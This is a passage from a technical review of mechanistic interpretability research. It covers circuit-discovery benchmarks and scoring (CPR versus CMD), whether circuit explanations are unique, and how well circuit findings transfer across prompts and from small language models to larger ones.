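Both tracks use four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a network from InterpBench in the circuit track. The organisers include an ordinary model on a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right. Everyone uses the same pairs of prompts, and final scores come from a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that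 don't appear in the public data.

Nobody knows the true circuits in the four ordinary models, so the circuit track grades against the model's behaviour. Let *m*(*C*) be the logit difference when everything outside circuit *C* is patched, *m*(*N*) the full network's logit difference, and *m*(∅) the value when everything is patched. Faithfulness is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

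Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, which avoids having to choose one size. Plotting *f* against the share *k* of the network kept gives a curve, and MIB summarises it in two ways:

CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*.

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and it is higher for circuits that make the model do well on the task. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and it is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. CMD is therefore the more relevant score for explaining what the model does.

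The two scores can disagree badly. If *f* is 1 at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If *f* is 3 at every size, CPR rises to 3, but CMD is 2, which is much worse than the score of about 0.7 for a random ordering of edges. CMD is always at least CPR − 1.

### What the circuit track found

Gradient-based attribution and learned masks performed best in the original comparison. The table shows some of the attribution results. "EAP-IG, activations" is a variant that averages slopes while blending a component's activations instead of the prompts. The InterpBench column shows agreement with the known circuit, where 1 is perfect, and the other columns show CMD.

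| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Harder science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| EAP, patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

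The ranking on the known circuit doesn't predict the rankings in the other columns well. EAP with averages beat EAP with patching on InterpBench but did worse in all four tests on ordinary models. The table doesn't show why. It may be partly because MIB tests every circuit with patching, which favours methods that also search with it. The InterpBench network could also be unrepresentative, or a method could be good at recovering the right edges without being good at reproducing behaviour.

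Three teams entered the competition's circuit track. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their best version averaged the scores from three kinds of EAP with those from Edge Pruning, which they initialised with EAP-IG's scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it achieved a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best single gradient method and 2.30 for exact patching. They submitted results for only three model-task combinations.

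Another team, led by Nikankin, noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. They recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. These circuits had some of the best CMD scores, but the gains were small because existing methods were already close to zero. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD fell from 0.03 to 0.02. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, CMD was worse than for plain EAP (0.45 compared with 0.09), although that task has only 50 private test questions.

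The third team scored whole paths from input to output. This worked well on IOI in GPT-2 small (a CMD of 0.02) but badly on the same task in Qwen (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was best on both scores. They did not compare how much computation the methods used.

### Matryoshka Attribution and the problem with CPR

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reported an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the next entry on the leaderboard. Their method learns a single ranking of components that should work at every circuit size:

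1. Give every component a score *s*, starting at zero.
2. Choose a circuit size *k* at random.
3. Give each component a mask of *σ*(*s* + *c*), where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choose *c* so that the masks add up to *k*.
4. Run the network with each component blended between its normal and patched values according to its mask.
5. Adjust the scores to improve the result, then repeat with a new size and a new pair of prompts.

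Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. If *k* is 1, their masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. If *k* is 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask rises with *k*, so the larger circuits contain the smaller ones. Ordinary mask training fixes the size in advance, so it must be repeated for each new size. Covering many sizes that way took about 50 times as much computation, and the resulting circuits still scored lower.

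The size of the lead mostly reflects a weakness in CPR. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' average faithfulness across all sizes is 5.6, so they favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Since CMD is at least CPR − 1, the same circuits must have an average CMD of at least 4.6. This is expected because the method was trained to maximise the logit difference, which rewards leaving out components that normally lower the right answer's score, such as the two such heads in the IOI circuit, even though they are part of how the model works.

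*Slaying the Hydra* reached a similar conclusion by testing the published Matryoshka circuits made of whole components rather than edges. Most of their CPR advantage came from faithfulness above 1. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, their average CMD works out at about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for an untuned run of JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner's own developers made that comparison, but they also report that Matryoshka's faithfulness rose earlier, so it did better on a score that emphasises small circuits and ignores overshooting.

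Arora and colleagues acknowledge the overshooting problem and also point out that CPR gives half of the total weight to circuits containing 50–100% of the network, and only a hundredth to circuits below 1%. A random ordering gets about 0.25 from the upper half alone. They propose a score called compactness, which measures how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in size. On this score, Matryoshka Attribution was ahead of integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly behind for others. It is clearly a strong method, but its lead is much smaller than it appears on the leaderboard.

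### Finding variables that people have named

The variable track starts with a candidate algorithm and asks where the model stores one of its variables. It includes an extra task about cities, where the variables are a city's country, continent and language. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), averaged over layers and sets of prompt pairs. These are the results for Llama, in percent:

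| Variable | DAS | Mask on raw dimensions | Mask on autoencoder features | Whole vector | Best non-linear entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 | 84 |
| City's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 | 70 |
| City's language | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 | 72 |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 | 53 |
| Position of the right choice | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 | 81 |
| Answer token | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 | 95 |

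Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation to find the variable, did best among the original methods. The masks in the next two columns learn which existing dimensions or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to swap. SAE features did no better than raw dimensions, which MIB calls neurons though many are coordinates of the residual stream. This is a fairly narrow test of SAEs, because it measures whether their features match variables chosen by people, which the SAEs weren't trained to do.

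Averaging over layers makes the test harder to pass by accident. For the answer token, swapping the whole vector at the best layer gave an IIA of 100% in both Gemma and Llama, so a perfect score at one layer doesn't show that a method has isolated the variable.

Hirlimann's team, the only one to enter this track of the competition, added non-linear steps to DAS. One version applies a simple function that compresses large values, and the other also uses a small MLP during training. Both improved the scores on cities in Llama by about 8 to 12 points. But Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit, so part of the gain could come from the map computing the variable itself. The simpler version did about as well as the one with the MLP, which slightly reduces this concern. Arad and colleagues still want further controls, and an obvious one is to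 run both versions on a model with random weights.

Low scores are ambiguous too. Every original method scored between 29% and 33% on the carried digit in Gemma. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or Gemma may not add by carrying. If Gemma adds along parallel paths, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, a method that correctly found no carried digit would still score low.

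## Whether there is a single right explanation

A benchmark that grades a search against one known circuit is based on the assumption that there is one right answer. Most circuit research also relies on this assumption without stating it. Researchers write about "the circuit" for a task, and when two methods return different circuits, they usually ask which one is better.

Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption for a fixed behaviour of a fixed network, which excludes differences between models trained from different seeds. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests used. Two explanations conflict if they cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the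 network.

### The many readings of exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute it as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The two algorithms give the same output for all four possible input pairs, so only the network's internal values could show which one it uses.

Even those values can be ambiguous. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and answers 1 if *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ is above 0.5:

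| *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we count any value of *h*₁ above 0.5 as a 1, *h*₁ stands for "*a* or *b*" and *h*₂ for "*a* and *b*". The last step could then be either "*h*₁ and not *h*₂" or "*h*₁ and *h*₂ differ". These two rules disagree only when *h*₁ counts as 0 and *h*₂ is 1, which never happens on an ordinary input, but we can distinguish them with an intervention. If we run the network on (0, 0) and replace *h*₂ with its value from (1, 1), the total is −2 and the network outputs 0, which matches only the first rule.

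Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to label its neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them. Both algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with a combined total of 159 minimal alignments with the network.

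The problem is somewhat smaller than the number of readings suggests. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in a similar network, but only ten remain if we ignore the label on the last gate. Readings that differ only in that label conflict only on combinations that never occur, like the two rules above. Other differences are more serious. For example, one neuron in that circuit stands for "not both" or for "neither", depending on where we put the boundary between 0 and 1. The 159 alignments are also harder to dismiss, because each passed a test that used interventions.

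Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal alignment, and none had exactly one reading.

Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, at least up to four gates. This would make sense if a network that does more tasks has less spare capacity, and it gives some hope for language models, which do a huge number of tasks. But the problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with each of these.

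### Two circuits for the same sentence

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but finding two that do the same task is enough to show that neither is unique. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that can do indirect object identification (IOI) when every other edge is set to zero. They found one by training masks, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

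The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Twenty searches that differed only in their random starting points had just 20 edges in common, so the penalty was not the main reason for the small overlap.

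Chen and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that many different mechanisms for the task are active in the model at the same time. When they removed the first circuit's edges from the full network, accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit remained. So the second circuit works alone but not when the rest of the network is running beside it. This suggests that at least some of these circuits are procedures researchers can extract from the network, not ones it normally uses.

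The test was also easy to pass, because the circuit only had to score one name above another. With Edge Pruning, circuits trained only to get the answer right overlapped by as little as 6%. When Chen and colleagues trained them to match all of the model's next-token probabilities, the lowest overlap was 34%.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Circuits also vary with the prompts used to find them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues varied how common the words were while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contains five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The team ran ACDC on four frequency bands and a mixture, with three samples of each, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

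In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. Circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of the edges found in either one, while circuits from two samples of the same band shared only 38%. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the team started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, which is 97% as much. In the other models, the gain on the other bands was between 81% and 96% of the gain on the band itself. The edges found in only one band therefore helped with words of every frequency. In all but the smallest model, the edges found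 in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only the common ones.

The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because the circuits found with rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the other circuits.

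They also swapped internal states between bands, and the answer followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words. It doesn't show that the model reaches the answer in the same way, because the swap replaced the whole residual stream at the last word and worked best in late layers, where the answer may already be largely settled.

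A control experiment makes the overall result more convincing because it shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist. The team trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to look up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave much the same result as the copying task.

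### When one task needs several circuits

Other prompt changes seem to alter the mechanism itself. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the grammar, the complexity or the kind of words. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on other versions of the same task. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs:

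| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The copying circuits all transferred, which fits the Pythia results, but the box circuits often didn't. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

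The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because if only one circuit transfers, the other may be a smaller part of the same mechanism.

A standard search would hide these differences, because it averages its scores over all the prompts and returns a single circuit. Rai and colleagues showed this by deliberately mixing addition with the box task in Llama-3.1-8B:

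| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture is faithful to both tasks, but 15% of its edges come only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains one mechanism.

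Rai and colleagues propose first grouping the prompts on which the same edges score highly, then searching for a circuit for each group. The grouping separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the groups largely matched the two versions, and in four cases different circuits clearly explained different versions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

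The same components may do different things on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. For each head that attends to a word, the method looks for a small set of earlier contributions whose removal would make the head stop attending to that word. The circuits fell into clear groups. In GPT-2, the groups depended mainly on which name came first, while in Pythia they depended on smaller changes in wording. The same heads often appeared in different groups but received different signals.

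### Circuit stability

If a model uses different circuits for different versions of a task, this may help explain why it fails on some of them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures how much a circuit changes across parts of a task. Sun scores each edge by the change in performance when it is ablated, and keeps every edge's score rather than choosing a cut-off for which edges belong in the circuit. The similarity of two circuits is the rank correlation between their edge scores. Circuit stability is the average similarity over pairs of subtasks, or the lowest such average if there are several ways to divide the task.

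Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on 64 addition subtasks, one for each pairing of lengths from one to eight digits. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for "the same circuit", the subtasks formed about five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This suggests that Gemma hasn't fully learned that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*.

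A stable circuit isn't always better. Adding brackets to a logical expression that contains only "not" doesn't change its meaning, but Phi-1.5 switched to a measurably different circuit and its accuracy fell by 40%. When the expression also contains "and", brackets can change the meaning, so changing circuits is appropriate. Phi-1.5 also changed circuits in this case, and its accuracy held up much better.

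These are correlations from a few case studies, so they don't show that unstable circuits cause the mistakes. The number of circuits also depends heavily on the threshold for how similar two circuits must be to count as one. At 0.4, all 64 addition subtasks belong to one family, while near 1 each has its own. The question of how many mechanisms Gemma uses to add therefore has no answer until someone chooses a threshold.

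### Is a useful explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses to their results. The most permissive is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Sun's work gives this view some support, since comparing circuits revealed where a model was likely to fail without identifying which algorithm it used.

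The comparison with physics makes circuits look better than they are, though, because two circuits can agree on the prompts used to find them and disagree on others, as the box circuits did. The choice of explanation matters in these untested cases, which are the ones that people who want to audit a model care about most.

Circuits may also be less useful for controlling a model than they seem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits of attention heads and MLP layers found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Disabling such a circuit to stop one behaviour would probably damage many others.

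### Should the simplest explanation win?

Another response is to prefer the smallest circuit or the shortest algorithm. This would rule out many needlessly complicated explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one remained. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

The simplest circuit can also be a poor description of the network. Chen and colleagues found an IOI circuit with only three edges that gets 86.7% of prompts right by itself. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head, then to the output. That head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the score of the name they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so its attention can't depend on the words in the prompt. It probably attends about equally to every word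 and lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name appears. If "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, "Mary" would then get the higher score. If so, this method works on most prompts but leaves out nearly everything that the full network does to find the answer.

Removing any one of the circuit's three edges from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

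### Would stricter tests leave only one?

Méloux and colleagues suggest using causal abstraction more fully, so that an explanation must cover all of the network's internal states, with a justification for any part left out. This would resolve some of the apparent conflicts. An explanation that covers only one of two working routes would fail, as it would under the completeness test for circuits. Two such partial explanations conflict only if each is presented as the whole mechanism.

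So far, stricter tests have reduced the disagreement between explanations but not ended it. Matching all the next-token probabilities raised the overlap between IOI circuits, but most of their edges still differed, and part of the increase may come from the circuits being larger. In the exclusive-or networks, many alignments still had perfect IIA.

Proofs of uniqueness need further assumptions, such as UCAD's anchor condition. Nobody knows whether real networks satisfy that condition. Without limits on the alignment map, any algorithm that solves the task can match the network perfectly, so even a perfect match is weak evidence for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also suggest combining several kinds of test, which would make an explanation more trustworthy even if others remained possible.

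### One mechanism described too finely

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a more reassuring interpretation. When several routes carry the same information, small differences between prompts can determine which ones ACDC keeps, so the resulting lists of edges look different but describe the same mechanism. This explains the copying results well and may also explain some of the exclusive-or alignments. In one network, for example, either of two neurons could stand for "*a* or *b*" in the same algorithm.

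It can't explain everything. "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*" use different intermediate steps, so they are different algorithms at any level of detail that includes those steps. The box and IOI circuits that failed to transfer in either direction also don't look like interchangeable descriptions. The copying study treats each edge as the same at every word and doesn't look inside components, so it could miss differences like those Franco and colleagues found in the signals that attention heads receive.

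Coarser descriptions usually agree more, but they may be less informative. If we treated the whole network as one component, every explanation would agree. Li and Subramani measured this trade-off by finding a circuit for each prompt and checking how much of it also appeared in at least half of the other prompts' circuits. The median was 88.6% for circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, but these circuits were barely specific to their tasks. For circuits made of individual neurons, the median was only 3.9%, but removing these circuits mainly damaged the task they came from.

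Coarser tests can also make a circuit look better than it is. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was between 12% and 62%, depending on the model. It rose to between 51% and 99% when they kept every outgoing edge of the same components, because this restored connections that weren't in the circuit. They recommend testing the exact edges, running the search at least three times, and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Researchers should also test each circuit on the other's prompts before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms.

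## Whether findings carry over to larger models

Most of the circuits described so far come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and many come from GPT-2 small, but the systems people most want to audit are much larger. Researchers who say that circuit discovery "scales" can mean that a search still runs on a larger model, that it finds a structure that passes the usual tests, or that this structure matches the one found in a small model. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

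### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at circuit analysis of a large model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, answers multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. They examined only how Chinchilla finds the letter that goes with the correct answer, not how it determines which answer is correct.

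Studying a smaller model would not have helped, because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about chance, compared with 68% for the full-sized model. Even on a made-up test that required no knowledge, only the largest version did better than guessing.

The search took little compute. If we hold the final normalisation step fixed, the logits are a sum of the components' outputs, so one run per prompt gives every component's direct effect. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. When the team patched in the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different answer, Chinchilla mostly switched to that question's letter.

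The most informative of these were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. They rely on earlier "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. This account covers only the last steps of the computation. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the team couldn't explain.

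Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should also work with other labels.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
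| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | The compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance |
| Numbers instead of letters | Chinchilla did the task badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The heads apparently use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D. The result for numbers is less informative, since Chinchilla could hardly do the task with numbers. But the results for random letters show that the explanation was incomplete, which the team could not have learned from ordinary questions.

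### A circuit with a thousand edges

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model whose graph has 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts with instructions and another using prompts with three worked examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
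|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit nearly matched the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. The match is slightly worse than it looks, because the circuit found with instructions gave a different answer from the model on 10% of prompts with instructions. In some of these cases the circuit was right and the model was wrong, which partly offset the circuit's mistakes.

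The two circuits shared over 1,700 times as many edges as expected by chance, and the shared edges alone did fairly well. This suggests that the model evaluates the expressions in much the same way whether it gets instructions or examples. However, Bhaskar and colleagues could not explain how it evaluates them, because what remained was too complicated to interpret even after the search had removed more than 99.9% of the edges. They examined a small region of the circuit and offered a conjecture about it, but left the rest unexplained.

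### What researchers have searched since

Most later work has used smaller models than these. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, say that most direct circuit discovery is still done on models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer. Boundless DAS was tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, and the largest model He and colleagues audited had 7.6 billion. *Slaying the Hydra* says its method scales to large models, but the largest it tests is Llama-3.1-8B.

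AI companies have gone further with attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In its February 2026 report on the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had experimented with attribution graphs as a practical tool for checking the model's alignment.

Many recent large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each MLP layer is divided into many separate blocks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) presents neuron graphs for two such models, one of which uses 10 of 512 experts for each token. Influence on the output was concentrated in relatively few experts. In five consecutive layers, though, pruning removed every neuron in the experts chosen for particular tokens. Those experts may matter little in these layers, or the attribution method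 may be missing their contribution, so it is not yet clear how far to trust the graphs.

### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether a small model's circuit recurs in larger ones. They used EAP-IG to search for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models of different sizes, with 154 copies of each model saved during training. The four tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

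The main types of attention head appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of text, and Name Movers between 2 and 8 billion, which is very early in a training run of 300 billion tokens.

Individual heads sometimes lost their roles, though performance on the tasks barely changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for promoting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that role just as another head took it on.

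To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues tested three links in the IOI circuit:

1. from the Name Movers and the heads that suppress repeated names to the output
2. from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers
3. from the heads that detect repetition to the S-Inhibition Heads.

Each link's score was the effect of ablating the named heads divided by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced the same target. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the link to the output. They stayed fairly steady after the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models.

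This is good evidence that the broad algorithm persists. But with a score of 50%, other heads could still contribute a lot, and the team was looking for roles that Wang and colleagues had already described. It could therefore have missed an additional mechanism in the larger models.

Some details differed between models. The larger models had Duplicate Token Heads in their circuits, but the 160-million-parameter model did not. In all the Pythia circuits, the heads that suppress repeated names helped by lowering the score of the wrong name. In GPT-2 small, similar heads made the right answer less likely.

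Circuits also tended to contain more components in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. So even if the algorithm stays the same, its circuit is probably harder to read in a larger model. The search also takes more compute, because EAP-IG needs the same number of runs for any model but each run takes longer. Tigges and colleagues left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models for this reason.

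### Parts that serve several tasks

If a model had a completely separate circuit for every task, a list of its circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for parts that serve more than one task. They first found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large as GPT-2 small. They then compared it with the circuit for a task that looks quite different:

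"On the table, there is a blue pencil, a black necklace ..."

Both tasks require the model to copy one of several words from the prompt. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 belonged to both. The main difference is how the model chooses the word. In IOI, S-Inhibition Heads direct the Name Movers away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three content gatherer heads, similar to those in Chinchilla, direct the same kind of copying heads towards the object in the question. When the team stopped these three heads from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give.

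GPT-2 medium initially answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When the researchers made four heads act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, because the researchers used a circuit from one task to predict the effect of an intervention on another.

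The overlap figure depends on how many heads count as important, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. They also chose two tasks they expected to need similar processes. Greater-Than shares essentially no specific heads or roles with IOI in GPT-2 small, so reuse doesn't extend to every task.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If circuits do carry over, researchers should be able to use a small model to predict which parts of a larger one matter. Shao and colleagues tried this with a learned conversion table. Let *s* be the list of importance scores for the small model's heads and MLP layers. The method predicts scores for the larger model by multiplying by a matrix *W*:

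*ŝ* = *sW*.

It turns these scores into masks on the larger model's components. Training adjusts *W* until the masked model's output is close to normal while the masks stay small. The team trained one *W* on several tasks and tested it on another, so the method could not rely on memorising the right components for each task.

The best results came from using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict circuits in a 3-billion-parameter one. On tasks left out of training, the predicted circuits had an average circuit performance ratio (CPR) of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random circuits. Circuits that matched the model at every circuit size would score 1, so the predicted circuits came out ahead partly because the direct search did badly on this model.

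Prediction worked less well when the difference in model size was larger. The table shows results on multiple-choice questions, for which Shao and colleagues report the best of their training settings for each pair of models. The last column is the predicted circuit's improvement over random divided by the direct search's.

| Models | CPR, predicted circuit | CPR, direct search | Share of the improvement recovered |
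|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | Over 100% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Scrambling the small model's scores generally made the predictions worse, so those scores contained useful information. But matching layers at the same relative depth did no better than chance, so researchers can't expect to find a component in the corresponding place in a larger model. Training *W* requires tens of thousands of prompts and many interventions on the larger model, so the method saves effort only if researchers reuse it for many tasks. The low scores for Qwen don't show that its larger models use different algorithms, since a single conversion table may be too simple to match the parts.

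Transfer between model families is probably harder still. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models with about 1 billion parameters each. In all of them, basic parts such as induction heads formed within the first 2% of training, much as in Pythia. But the circuits that combine these parts to do a task differed between architectures. If this also holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more, researchers would need to search each one separately.

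Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can do the same job, so comparisons between models need tests of what the parts do, like the three links in the Pythia study. Rai and colleagues found that even within one model, circuits for variants of the same task shared on average only 30% to 66% of their top edges.

### Can we extrapolate to the largest models?

The argument for extrapolating is that models of different sizes learn from similar text, so they have the same problems to solve and tend to develop the same useful components. In Pythia, these components appeared at similar points in training and formed much the same algorithm across a range of sizes. In GPT-2 medium, some of them served more than one task. A much larger model therefore probably contains them too, and researchers can study small models to learn what to look for.

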